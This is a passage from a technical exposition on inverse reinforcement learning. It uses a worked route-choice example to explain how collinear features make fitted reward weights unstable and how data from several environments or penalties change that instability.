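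After 24 hours of training for each method, the compressed version had mixed results against an earlier algorithm that alternates single policy and reward updates. On the larger task, a continuous control problem, the compressed version had a higher rank correlation between learned and true returns (0.972 against 0.908), but the earlier algorithm fitted the expert's actions slightly better and earned a slightly higher true return. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the compressed version fitted the expert's actions much better but had a lower rank correlation (0.870 against 0.892). Even a high rank correlation would not establish the individual reward weights, because moving along a flat direction adds nearly the same amount to the return of every trajectory the learned policy is likely to produce.

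## Weights that swing under small changes in the demonstrations

Running gradient ascent to the maximum removes the errors from stopping early. But the maximum depends on the demonstrations, and a slight change in them can move it far along a flat direction.

### The sensitivity formula

At the maximum θ̂, the predicted feature averages equal the demonstrated ones. If the demonstrated averages change by a small amount Δf̃, the weights have to change by an amount Δθ̂ that shifts the predicted averages equally far. Since H is the derivative of the predicted averages with respect to the weights, HΔθ̂ ≈ Δf̃, and so

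Δθ̂ ≈ H⁻¹Δf̃.

Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the weights move by 1/λ times the change in the averages. This formula does not apply to null directions, where λ is zero.

Take the 100 Sunday drivers, of whom 88 go the long way and 55 use the fast road. Their fitted weights are 1.000 for distance and −0.004 for time. Now let ten of the 55 use the street instead, so that 45 use the fast road. The average distance falls from 0.77 to 0.75, and the average time rises from 0.75 to 0.77. At the fitted weights the eigenvalue for (1, −1) is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198, so the formula predicts that the distance weight falls by 0.02/0.0198 = 1.01 and the time weight rises by the same amount. The exact calculation gives

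θ1 + θ2 = artanh(0.76) = 0.996 and θ1 − θ2 = artanh(−0.10)/0.1 = −1.003,

so the new weights are −0.004 for distance and 1.000 for time. The sum has not moved, because just as many drivers go the long way as before. The first set of weights describes people who enjoy distance and are indifferent to time, and the second describes the reverse. Each driver who changes roads moves both weights by about 0.1.

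A much larger change in the averages can move the weights less if it lies in the steep direction. If ten drivers switch from the long way to the short one, average distance and average time both fall by 0.2, ten times as much as before, but each weight falls by only 0.18.

The likelihood provides only weak evidence for one of these descriptions over another. With 55 drivers on the fast road, equal weights of 0.5 have a total log-likelihood only 0.5 below the maximum, so the data are 1.65 times as probable at the maximum. The swapped weights, 0 for distance and 1 for time, have a log-likelihood 2.0 below the maximum, which makes the data about 7 times as probable at the maximum. A swing from 55 to 45 is also not unusual. If the true weights are 0.5 and 0.5, drivers have no preference between the fast road and the street, and the number taking the fast road will differ by ten or more between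 two separate samples of 100 drivers about 18% of the time.

The formula is a linear approximation, and it fails where the curvature changes quickly. If 98 of the 100 drivers went the long way, θ1 + θ2 would be 1.95. One more would raise it by 0.35 to 2.30, but the formula predicts a rise of only 0.26. If all 100 went the long way, the estimate would be infinite.

### Sampling noise

Drawing a new sample of drivers changes f̃ by chance. If the model is true and transitions are deterministic, the feature counts of one trajectory have covariance H, and the average over m independent demonstrations has covariance H/m. Along an eigenvector, the standard deviation of that average is √(λ/m). This is small in a flat direction, for the same reason that the direction is flat: the feature counts hardly vary along it. Dividing by λ gives the error in the weights:

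√(λ/m) / λ = 1/√(mλ).

For the Sunday drivers, the noise in the feature averages has a standard deviation of 0.092 in the steep direction and 0.014 in the flat one. The corresponding errors in the weights are 0.11 and 0.71. The weight error is therefore 6.5 times larger in the flat direction, even though the noise in the averages is 6.5 times smaller there.

In matrix form, the sensitivity formula multiplies the noise covariance H/m by H⁻¹ on both sides, so the weights have covariance H⁻¹/m. The square roots of the diagonal entries of H⁻¹/m are the usual standard errors, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

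| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance weight | 1.000 | 0.508 | 0.00 to 2.00 |
| Time weight | −0.004 | 0.508 | −1.00 to 0.99 |
| Sum of the weights | 0.996 | 0.154 | 0.69 to 1.30 |
| Distance weight minus time weight | 1.003 | 1.005 | −0.97 to 2.97 |

The separate intervals for the distance and time weights allow both to be 0.9, but the interval for their sum rules this out. The errors in the two weights have a correlation of −0.95, so if one estimate is too high, the other is probably too low by nearly the same amount. To see this, an analyst needs the full covariance matrix, or at least the standard errors of the sum and the difference.

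The usual significance test would be misleading here. With 55 drivers on the fast road, the distance weight is just significantly different from zero at the 5% level and the time weight is not. With 45, the reverse is true. Two research groups with samples of 100 drivers could therefore publish opposite findings about what drivers care about, even though both samples are compatible with weights of 0.5 on distance and 0.5 on time.

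Inverting only the diagonal entries of H would understate the uncertainty in the weights. The entry for distance is 0.432, which gives a standard error of 1/√(100 × 0.432) = 0.152. That would be correct if we already knew the time weight, but we have to estimate it too, which makes the variance 11 times as large. This ratio is called the variance inflation factor, and for two features with correlation ρ it equals 1/(1 − ρ²).

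Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 10,300 trips for the distance weight and about 950 for the sum of the weights.

### When the demonstrations vary more than the model predicts

The simple formula H⁻¹/m assumes that the demonstrators behave exactly as the fitted model does. If they do not, the covariance of the demonstrated feature counts, Σ, can differ from H. The noise in f̃ then has covariance Σ/m, and the covariance of the weights is, for large m,

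H⁻¹ΣH⁻¹/m.

Statisticians call this the sandwich formula. The correction is small in the four-route example, where the 100 commuters' trips split 40, 40, 12 and 8. It changes the standard error of the distance weight from 0.504 to 0.509 and that of the time weight from 0.504 to 0.499. The correction matters more when a population mixes opposite tastes. Suppose three routes have hilliness −1, 0 and +1, and half of the drivers take the flattest and half the hilliest. The average hilliness is zero, so the fitted weight is zero. The variance of hilliness is then 2/3 under the model but 1 in the data, so the correct standard error is 22% larger than the simple one.

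Researchers who model travel choices use such corrections routinely. *Estimating the perturbed utility route choice model with trip-level data* (2026) uses the sandwich form for a related model of route choice. *ResLogit* (2019), which adds a neural network to a standard model of travel choices, compares robust standard errors with simple ones, which assume the model is correct. Some coefficients, including one that links cycling to trips for meetings, are no longer significant when the robust errors are used.

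Both formulas also require independent demonstrations. If ten drivers supply ten trips each, and each driver repeats the same choice of road every time, the 100 trips contain no more information about that choice than ten trips by different people. The standard error of θ1 − θ2 is then about 3.2 rather than 1.0. Counting each driver as one observation instead of each trip corrects the calculation.

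### Chance in the environment adds noise but no curvature

In random environments, Σ exceeds H even if the model is exactly right. The demonstrated averages also contain the luck of the sample, so Σ is H plus the dynamics covariance, Cov(C). The weights then have covariance

H⁻¹/m + H⁻¹ Cov(C) H⁻¹/m.

For the driver who might meet a traffic jam, the jam feature had a total variance of 1 at θ = 0, of which 0.36 came from the choice of road. Matching the average number of jams in 100 trips gives the weight on jams a standard error of √(1/100)/0.36 = 0.28. Fitting the road choices directly gives 1/√(100 × 0.36) = 0.17. The first method needs almost three times as many trips for the same precision because it attributes chance variation in traffic to the driver's preferences.

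Random variation in the demonstrations shifts the weights more in a flat direction. Noise from the agent's own choices shrinks along with the curvature, but noise from the environment need not. Suppose that random delays near the destination make every Sunday trip take 0.5 units more or less time, with equal probability, whatever the route. These delays add nothing to the curvature, since no choice affects them. But with 100 trips they raise the standard error of the time weight from 0.51 to 1.39, and that of the distance weight to 1.33, although they never change the distance of any trip. The fit can account for a chance surplus of time only by raising the time weight, and it then has to lower the distance weight to keep the sum of the two the same.

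Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that the likelihood of the agent's actions avoids the extra noise when the model is right, but the feature-matching objective is always concave. In the Sunday example the action likelihood is also concave, so we could use it to recover the standard error of 0.51. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say it is an open problem, even in simple environments with finitely many states, whether some IRL algorithm can always combine the lower noise with efficient computation.

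### Error rates for finite samples

The covariance formulas hold in the limit of large samples. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove bounds for finite samples in their 2026 paper. Let θ* be the weights that maximise the likelihood with unlimited demonstrations, and let e = θ̂ − θ* be the error from having only m. They measure it by the squared Hessian norm,

eᵀHe,

with H evaluated at θ*. This weights the error along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so that errors along flat directions count for little.

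Their main theorem applies when the weights and feature counts have bounded length and H has no zero eigenvalue. For a correct model with k weights, deterministic transitions and temperature 1, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ the squared error is at most a constant times

k log(1/δ)/m + B² log²(1/δ)/(λm²).

Here B is the maximum length of a trajectory's feature-count vector, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of H. The first term, which dominates in large samples, does not contain λ. Doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves the squared error, no matter how close to collinear the features are.

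Collinearity affects the theorem through the required sample size, which grows in proportion to 1/λ. The proof treats the likelihood as nearly quadratic around θ*, which is valid only if the sampling error in the weights is small enough for the curvature to stay about the same. When λ is small, errors along the flat direction are large, so more demonstrations are needed to reduce them. For the four routes with true weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the constants in the proof require about 60,000 trips for a 95% guarantee when ε = 0.1, and about 6 million when ε = 0.01.

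These figures are sufficient but far from necessary. In the example, θ1 − θ2 is almost a linear function of the share of drivers on the fast road, so the large-sample formula is already accurate along the flat direction with 100 trips. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a version with no minimum sample size, but its constants grow with the size of the weights the learner allows.

Villin and colleagues use a similar condition in their work on demonstrations from several environments. Their confidence region is an ellipsoid that is wide in directions where the accumulated curvature is low. They can guarantee that it contains the expert's weights only once the smallest eigenvalue that is not zero in every environment exceeds a threshold, which grows with the fourth power of the trajectory length. They call the resulting requirement conservative, and their method worked well in experiments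 with far fewer demonstrations.

A second theorem by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour shows that no estimator can improve on the k/m rate in the Hessian norm. In any small region of weight space, once m is large enough, every estimator has a squared error of at least ck/m with probability one half or more for some true weights in that region. The proof places at least 8ᵏ weight vectors in the region, far enough apart to count as different, but with policies so similar that any rule for guessing from m demonstrations which vector produced them is wrong more than half the time. The constant c in the proof is only about 0.00014, so the theorem establishes the rate of improvement but gives little information about the size of the error in a given sample. In deterministic environments with a correct model, the upper and lower bounds match apart from logarithmic factors.

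If the model is wrong or transitions are random, the "effective dimension", the sum of the diagonal entries of ΣH⁻¹, replaces the number of weights k in the upper bound. With the random delays above, the effective dimension for the Sunday drivers is 8.5, so the expected squared error is about four times as large as for a model with two weights and no delays. The effective dimension is at most B²/λ, so in the worst case the leading term of the error also grows as 1/λ and the required sample size as 1/λ².

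### What the Hessian norm leaves out

The individual weights can have large errors even when the error in the Hessian norm is small. Moving the weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1) gives an ordinary squared error of 2 but a squared error of only 0.04 in the Hessian norm. Raising both weights by 0.15 gives the same error in the Hessian norm, with an ordinary squared error of only about 0.05.

With 100 demonstrations and two weights, the expected squared Hessian norm of the error is 2/100, and each eigenvector contributes half of it. A contribution of 0.01 corresponds to an error of length √(0.01/0.845) = 0.11 in the steep direction and √(0.01/0.0198) = 0.71 in the flat direction. To bound the squared length of the error, we divide the bound on its squared Hessian norm by the smallest eigenvalue, which reintroduces the factor 1/λ that was missing from the leading term.

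The Hessian norm is a reasonable choice for predicting behaviour in the environment where the demonstrations took place. Half of its square approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learned policy and the policy at θ*, and it does not depend on the units of the features. The expected divergence is therefore about k/(2m), or 0.01 per trip for the Sunday drivers, and it would still be 0.01 if ε were 0.001. But the standard error of θ1 − θ2 would then be 100, so the theorem would guarantee good predictions on these roads while telling us almost nothing about the separate weights.

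### Errors that more demonstrations do not remove

All these rates describe the distance from θ̂ to θ*, the weights that unlimited demonstrations would give. If the features or the model are wrong, θ* can itself be far from the demonstrator's weights. As with the biased planner during gradient ascent, a constant error of size δ in the feature averages along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ moves the weights by about δ/λ, regardless of the number of demonstrations.

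Suppose the Sunday drivers' true weights are 0.5 for distance and 0.5 for time, so half of them use the fast road. The street runs close beside it, and the GPS wrongly records one in ten street trips as being on the fast road. The records then show 55% of drivers on the fast road, and the fitted weights approach 1.0 for distance and 0.0 for time.

Now suppose that the records are accurate, but the fast road is closed at random one day in ten and drivers who choose it end up on the street, so only 45% of trips use the fast road. A learner whose model omits closures attributes the shortfall to the drivers' tastes and estimates weights of 0.0 and 1.0. A feature missing from the model can have the same effect. If the fast road has a pleasant view, and that alone raises its share from 50% to 55%, the drivers' liking for the view appears in the fitted weights as a liking for distance.

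With 100 trips, the standard error of each weight is about 0.5, as large as these systematic errors. With 10,000 trips, the standard error is 0.05 and the fitted distance weight of 1.0 lies ten standard errors from the true value, so the larger sample makes the wrong value look well established. In general, the standard error equals the systematic error when m = λ/δ², and beyond that point more demonstrations mostly make the estimate more precise around the wrong value. The sandwich formula does not correct this, because it describes the spread of estimates around θ*, not the distance from θ* to the true weights.

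Systematic errors also differ in how much their effect on the weights grows as features become more collinear. Confusing the fast road with the street produces an error in the feature averages proportional to ε. Since λ is proportional to ε², halving ε doubles the resulting error in the weights. An error in measured distance need not shrink with ε. For example, if GPS noise lengthens the recorded tracks by 0.01 on average while the model takes its distances from a map, the distance weight rises by about 0.26. With ε = 0.05, it would rise by about 1.0, four times as much.

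In their survey, Arora and Doshi identify the same two sources of error in IRL, the wrong features and an inaccurate transition model. As an example of the second, they note that the transition probabilities have to reproduce noise in the expert's actuators. They also say features should distinguish between the different things an expert might care about, but distance and time do this badly on these four routes.

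Villin and colleagues also consider an expert who does not act as the model assumes, for instance because the learner uses the wrong temperature. Their guarantees then contain an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the best behaviour. This result bounds the loss in performance when the learned reward guides an agent, but the error in the weights along a flat direction could still be large.

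*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) infers reward weights from how the policy parameters of an agent that is still learning change between learning steps. For each step, the observer estimates how the feature expectations respond to the parameters, then uses least squares to find the weights that best explain the changes. The paper's bound on the weight error is proportional to 1/λ, where λ is a lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue of the least-squares matrix. One part of the bound shrinks as the observer watches more learning steps, but the part due to errors in the estimated responses shrinks only with more trajectories per step. In the paper's experiments, this second part did not noticeably affect the recovered weights, so the bias allowed by the bound may be negligible in practice.

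### Refits on real trips and drives

Transport researchers have estimated very similar models for years, often because they want the weights themselves. Zimmermann and Frejinger (2019), in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, connect this work to IRL and mention travellers' value of time as one quantity of interest. This value is a ratio of weights, and ratios can be even less stable than the weights. When ten Sunday drivers change roads, the ratio of the time weight to the distance weight goes from −0.004 to about −280.

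According to Zimmermann and Frejinger, the best-known route choice models treat whole paths as the options. The recursive logit instead treats a trip as a sequence of choices between road links. Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom (2013), in *A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set*, show that this sequence is equivalent to a single multinomial logit choice among all possible paths. A multinomial logit gives each path a probability proportional to the exponential of its utility, so when utility is linear in the features, the recursive logit has the same path distribution as maximum-entropy IRL.

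In *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis*, Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger (2015) fitted this model and an extension to 1,832 trips in the Swedish town of Borlänge. The features included travel time, left turns, U-turns and a constant for each link. The weights had the expected signs and were highly significant. To compare predictions, they refitted the models on 40 random selections of 80% of the trips. They describe the estimates as stable and attribute this to the large number of observations. So similar models can give stable weights on a real road network, at least with a few quite different features.

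However, refitting on 80% of the same trips is a weak test of stability. Any two subsets share most of their trips, and for large samples the estimates should scatter around the full-sample estimate by only about half its standard error. For the Sunday drivers, whose weights have a standard error of 0.51, such refits would move each weight by about 0.25. Every refit also uses the same map and list of features, so a systematic error would not make the weights look less stable. Mai and colleagues warn that the extended model may have an identification problem, because two groups of parameters depend on the same variation in the data, but they report that it did not arise with these trips.

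*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Learning* (2021) fits a separate set of maximum-entropy weights to each recorded segment of a driver's trajectory. The fitted weights vary between segments and depend on one another, and the method models them with a joint probability distribution meant to capture variation in the driver's behaviour. Some of that variation may well be real, but a driver with constant preferences would also produce scattered and correlated weights if the likelihood were flat in some direction. In repeated samples of 100 Sunday drivers with identical tastes, the two estimated weights would have a correlation of about −0.95. Separating changing preferences from estimation error would require comparing the observed scatter with the scatter that H⁻¹ΣH⁻¹/m predicts for a driver whose weights never change.

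## When flat directions matter, and what adds curvature

Estimated weights can vary widely along a flat direction from one sample to the next while predicting nearly the same behaviour. How much harm this does depends on what we use the weights for.

### Predicting behaviour on the same roads

Flatness is harmless if we only want to predict behaviour on the roads where we observed it. When ten of the Sunday drivers changed roads, the fitted weights moved from about (1, 0) to about (0, 1), but the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two learned policies is only 0.02. Their feature expectations differ by 0.028, so their expected scores differ by at most 0.028 under any weight vector of length 1 or less. A planner can therefore use either set of weights to forecast traffic on these four routes.

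Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) note that recovering the reward itself matters when we want to use it in a new environment.

Biologists who fit models of cells have had the same discussion. *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* examined 17 such models and found that the eigenvalues of every one spread over many orders of magnitude. It recommends judging a model by its predictions rather than its parameter values. The review *Calibration of ionic and cellular cardiac electrophysiology models* says that poorly constrained parameters are no problem provided the prediction we care about is insensitive to them.

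### A route where distance and time come apart

Suppose a bypass opens. Compared with the existing connection, it is one unit longer and one unit quicker, so we can give the bypass counts of (1, −1) and the existing connection (0, 0). A driver who chooses between the two takes the bypass with probability

exp(θ1 − θ2) / (1 + exp(θ1 − θ2)).

The predicted probability is 73% with weights of (1, 0) and 27% with weights of (0, 1). The divergence between the two predictions is 0.46, 23 times as large as on the old roads. We cannot tell from the old trips which prediction is right.

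We can calculate how uncertain a prediction about the bypass is before it opens. If two routes' counts differ by c, the log-odds between them are c·θ, and the estimate of c·θ from m old trips has variance cᵀH⁻¹c/m. For the 100 Sunday drivers, the fitted weights predict that 73% of drivers will take the bypass. They predict the same share for a different new road that is one unit longer and one unit slower than the existing connection. But the 95% interval is 28% to 95% for the bypass and 67% to 79% for the longer, slower road.

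The two predictions diverge less when the roads change only slightly. In a town where ε is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) predict the fast road on 60% and 40% of trips, and the divergence is 0.08. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) prove a general result of this kind in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They compare the subspaces of null directions in two environments by their principal angles, which generalize the angle between two lines to higher-dimensional subspaces. If the largest of these angles is small, a reward learned in one environment also works well in the other.

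Ecologists have tested both halves of the argument on real data. Maxent, a program that predicts where a species lives, fits a maximum-entropy distribution over places instead of routes, with climate variables as features. In *Collinearity in ecological niche modeling*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2019) fitted it to 22 North American carnivores and nine Australian marsupials. For testing, they held out either scattered records from the same area or whole blocks of territory. Collinearity among the training variables had little effect on accuracy, but accuracy fell when the correlations between variables changed from the training region to the test region, and when the test region had an unfamiliar climate.

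### Reading one weight as a preference

A single weight is a prediction about an environment where the features vary separately. A distance weight of 1 means that drivers choosing between two equally quick routes, one of them a unit longer, would take the longer one 73% of the time. The four routes never offer that choice. A distance weight of 0 would make that figure 50%, and it fits the old trips almost as well. Anyone who infers what drivers "care about" from the fitted weights is therefore extrapolating from the old trips, just like someone who predicts traffic on the bypass.

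The same confusion occurs in robots that learn from demonstrations without an explicit reward. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez et al., 2025) describes a person teaching a robot arm to pick up a coffee cup that always stands beside a bowl. The robot may learn to reach for a spot next to the bowl, which works until someone takes the bowl away. To prevent this, the teacher can show what matters by putting a marker on the cup or naming it aloud. A driver could likewise tell us that time matters more than distance, which would give us information about the flat direction from outside the trip data.

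### Adding curvature across environments

Demonstrations from different environments can be combined if the same weights produced all of them. The likelihood of the whole collection is then the product of the individual likelihoods (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022, *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The log-likelihoods and their second derivatives therefore add, so the total curvature is the sum of the curvature matrices of all the demonstrations.

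Suppose the drivers' weights are both 0.5. One trip on the old roads then contributes a curvature of 0.02 along the flat direction. A driver choosing between the bypass and the existing connection takes each route half the time. Along the unit vector in the direction (1, −1), the feature counts of the two routes are √2 and 0, so one such choice contributes a curvature equal to their variance, 2 × ¼ = 0.5. Four such choices contribute 2 in total, as much as 100 trips on the old roads.

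The bypass has its own blind spot. Both of its options have the same total of distance and time, so the choice contributes nothing along (1, 1). The two settings work best together:

| Demonstrations | Total curvature along (1, 1) | Total curvature along (1, −1) | Standard error of each weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 old trips | 84 | 2 | 0.51 |
| 100 old trips and 4 bypass choices | 84 | 4 | 0.36 |
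| 50 old trips and 50 bypass choices | 42 | 26 | 0.18 |
| 100 bypass choices | 0 | 50 | no estimate |

A new environment helps only if the agent must choose between options that differ in the poorly known combination. The road that is one unit longer and one unit slower would add no curvature along (1, −1), no matter how many drivers we observed.

It is also not enough for the rewards to be distinguishable in principle from two environments. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2024 paper gives an example with two states, in which the true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, the agent's actions don't affect where it goes next. In the second, a single action in state 0 slightly changes the transition probability. A reward with the wrong sign explains the first expert's behavior perfectly and the second's almost perfectly. But in a third environment, where the agent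 can choose to leave state 1, optimizing that reward makes it leave too often. However small the action's effect in the second environment, the example passes an earlier test from the literature, which checks only whether the two environments together identify the reward up to a constant.

They therefore replace the yes-or-no test with the second principal angle between the two environments' subspaces. (The first angle is always zero, because adding a constant to every reward never affects behaviour in their setting.) Their bound on the transfer error is inversely proportional to the squared sine of half this angle, so halving a small angle roughly quadruples the bound. They tested the prediction in a windy grid world, with one expert in a north wind and one in an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments differ more, and the learned reward was then closer to the true one and worked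 better in a south wind. The bound has large constants and, they say, covers the worst case, so it is more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting the size of an error.

Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, tested the idea with a robot arm that should keep away from a laptop but not from the cup beside it. Moving the arm away from the laptop also moves it away from the cup, and none of the four models could learn from these corrections that the laptop was the reason for them. The researchers then kept the arm's path fixed and moved the laptop. One model now learned something close to the true preference. Two others learned to avoid too wide an area, and the fourth still did not connect the avoidance with the laptop. The new data contained the missing information, but a model also needed suitable inputs to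 use it. The researchers made all the corrections themselves, so the study doesn't show how ordinary users would correct the scene.

All of this requires the weights to be the same across demonstrations. If the people we observe on the bypass are commuters and the people on the old roads are Sunday drivers, the weights that maximize the sum of the two log-likelihoods describe neither group. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) show in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* that pooling experts with different preferences can itself create misleading correlations, which end up in the learned reward and fail when the dynamics change.

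### Choosing where to ask for the next demonstration

When demonstrations are hard to collect, it helps to choose the next environment carefully. Kleine Buening and colleagues give the example of a maze with three goals. If the maze is fixed, the expert always walks to the nearest goal, so repeated demonstrations never reveal where the other two are. Their method searches for the maze in which the current beliefs about the reward would lead to the largest expected loss, and the expert gives the next demonstration there. It worked well in experiments, but they did not prove how many demonstrations it needs.

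Villin and colleagues use the curvature instead. Their learner has a finite list of environments, chooses one in each round, and receives one or more expert trajectories from it. After k rounds it adds up the curvature matrices of the environments it has used, one for each round, to get the accumulated matrix Hk. The confidence ellipsoid for the expert's weights θ* is then

(θ − θ̂)ᵀHk(θ − θ̂) ≤ r²,

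and whether its long directions matter depends on where we want to use the reward. For an environment P with curvature matrix HP, the information gain is

g(P) = the largest value of vᵀHPv / vᵀHkv over all directions v.

g(P) is large when some change of weights would noticeably alter behaviour in P but the data so far hardly constrain that change. Villin and colleagues measure transfer by the expected reward, including the entropy term, that an agent loses in P by using the learned weights instead of the expert's. At temperature 1, this loss equals the divergence of the learned policy from the expert's. They prove that the loss is at most a constant times g(P)r².

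The 100 old trips have total curvatures of 84 and 2. Another old trip has a gain of 0.84/84 = 0.02/2 = 0.01, and a bypass choice has a gain of 0.5/2 = 0.25. In an ordinary 95% confidence region, r² is about 6, so by the quadratic formula, the divergence within that region can reach 0.03 on the old roads and 0.75 on the bypass.

The selection rule is to query the environment with the largest gain, which here is the bypass. Each choice we observe there raises the curvature along (1, −1) by 0.5, which lowers the gain from the next. If the estimated weights stayed at 0.5 and 0.5, the learner would observe 96 choices there before the two gains were equal.

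The true curvature depends on the expert's weights, which the learner does not know, so it has to compute the gains at its current estimate of them. The algorithm therefore starts with a warm-up phase, in which it goes through the list of environments in turn without using the estimate. The active phase, in which it uses the gains to choose environments, begins once the estimate is good enough for its curvature matrices to match the true ones up to a constant factor. Finding the gains takes little extra computation because it reuses the policies that the reward fit needs anyway.

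The rule works because querying an environment with gain g multiplies the determinant of Hk by at least 1 + g, while each eigenvalue of Hk can grow at most in proportion to the number of rounds. This limits how often the determinant can be multiplied by a large factor, so the largest remaining gain must shrink at a rate of about d/k, up to a logarithmic factor, where d is the number of independent directions in weight space that the environments on the list can identify together.

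Combining this with the size of the ellipsoid gives the transfer bound. After N trajectories in total, the loss in every environment on the list is at most of order

d × d* / N,

again up to logarithms, where d* is a version of the effective dimension from the error rates for a single environment. The bound requires that the warm-up takes no more than half of the rounds and that the number of trajectories per round is not too large. The length of the list affects only the warm-up. For a learner that keeps going through the list in turn, their analysis gives the same bound with the number of environments in place of d, because most of its queries may go to environments that have little left to reveal.

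For an environment not on the list, the bound has a second term that does not shrink with more data. This term is proportional to the curvature of the new environment along directions that no environment on the list can identify. For example, if fuel equals distance plus time in every available city, we cannot learn how drivers behave in a hilly city, whichever of the available cities we choose.

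### Results in random environments and mazes

Villin and colleagues tested the method on small simulated problems where they could compute everything exactly, using simulated experts that followed the assumed model. In the first experiment, each environment had 20 states and five actions, with a separate reward weight for each state-action pair. The learner could choose among ten environments and received 100 trajectories, one per round. The researchers used the principal angles between the environments' subspaces to control how much the environments differed. They set the warm-up to a third of the rounds because the length the theory requires depends on the unknown weights.

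The comparison included four other ways of learning a reward. Environment design comes from Kleine Buening and colleagues, and round-robin goes through the list of environments in turn. Fixed-environment IRL takes all its demonstrations from one environment, as does GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning). The comparison also included two imitation methods, which copy the expert's actions without a reward. These were behavioural cloning and RIME, which looks for one policy that works under many variations of the environment.

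When all ten environments revealed the same information, the methods performed about equally well. As the environments differed more, the methods that learned from only one of them performed worse than the others. The table gives the worst loss over 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100. In the "evenly different" sets, all pairs of environments differed by similar amounts. In the "unevenly different" sets, some environments were close to the others and some were isolated.

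| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active selection | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Fixed-environment IRL | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Behavioural cloning | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| RIME | 4.91 | 24.47 |

In the sets whose environments differ evenly from one another, most of the improvement comes from using several environments. Choosing among them actively adds little, and the active rule selected them almost as evenly as round-robin did. In the sets whose environments differ unevenly, the active rule concentrated on the environments most similar to the rest and on the most isolated one, and cut the loss by about a third compared with round-robin.

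The second experiment used 100 mazes on a 7 × 7 grid, all with the same three goals but different walls. Active selection without a warm-up needed 20 trajectories to reach the loss that round-robin reached with 100. The paper's figure of up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from this comparison. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 trajectories.

The rule often chose mazes in which walls cut the expert off from every goal. These demonstrations are still informative, because an expert that can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that no cell within reach is better than another. The choice also fits the earlier finding that predictable behaviour flattens the likelihood.

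In the unevenly different sets, spending a third of the rounds on the warm-up raised the loss by about 15% compared with no warm-up, and using round-robin throughout roughly tripled the loss. Planning the whole sequence in advance, with the curvature computed at zero weights, did nearly as well as the active rule in some of the random environments but worse than round-robin in the mazes.

The theorem probably does not explain these savings. Its bound for active selection is better than the one for round-robin only if there are more environments than identifiable directions. That condition most likely failed in both experiments, because there were 100 reward weights for ten random environments and 245 for 100 mazes. The experiments are good evidence that the rule works on small problems, but they leave the theoretical explanation largely untested.

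### What the method has to know in advance

The guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows the expert's temperature, which sets how random the expert's choices are. The learner must also be able to choose the environment and compute the best policy in each one. Researchers can move objects on a laboratory table or change the weather in a driving simulator, but they can rarely build a bypass to learn what drivers want. Sometimes they can use a road closure or a new toll instead.

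A wrong temperature is a fairly mild problem. Behaviour depends on the weights only through their ratio to the temperature, so if drivers are twice as random as we assume, all the fitted weights come out half as large. The ratios between the weights are still right, and so are the predictions for any road where drivers are as random as those in the data.

Missing features are more troublesome. In biology, *Convergence in parameters and predictions using computational experimental design* (Hagen, White and Tidor, 2013) used sets of complementary experiments to pin down the parameters of a simulated growth-factor pathway. *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* found that this approach can backfire when the model is only approximate, because well-chosen experiments make previously irrelevant parameters matter, including those the model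 leaves out. In both of its test cases, on cell signalling and DNA repair, the model predicted better when fitted to a few experiments than when fitted to several optimally selected ones.

In the earlier Sunday-driver example, a pleasant view missing from the model raises the share of the fast road from 50% to 55%. With unlimited old trips, the fit gives weights of about 1 and 0 instead of the true 0.5 and 0.5, but it predicts the 55% correctly. If we add an equal number of bypass choices, where neither option has a view and drivers split evenly, the weights move to 0.52 and 0.48 because the bypass choices have 25 times the curvature. These weights are much closer to the true ones, but the model now predicts 50.2% for the fast road on the old trips, where the actual share is 55%.

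Whether this is harmful again depends on the purpose. It makes forecasts of traffic on the old roads worse, but it helps someone who wants to know the drivers' tastes. With 10,000 trips in each setting, the fast road's share has a standard error of half a percentage point, so a gap of nearly five points would also show that the model is missing something, which the old trips alone could not have shown.

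### Penalties and fewer features

Two common treatments make the fitted weights look more stable without adding any information about the agent.

The first is a ridge penalty, which subtracts ½c(θ1² + θ2²) from the average log-likelihood. This adds c to every eigenvalue of the curvature matrix. With c = 0.1, the smaller eigenvalue for the Sunday drivers rises from 0.02 to 0.12, the condition number falls from 43 to 8, and gradient ascent becomes much faster. The fitted weights are 0.53 for distance and 0.37 for time. If ten drivers switch from the fast road to the street, the two weights swap values, so each changes by 0.16. Without the penalty, each would change by 1.

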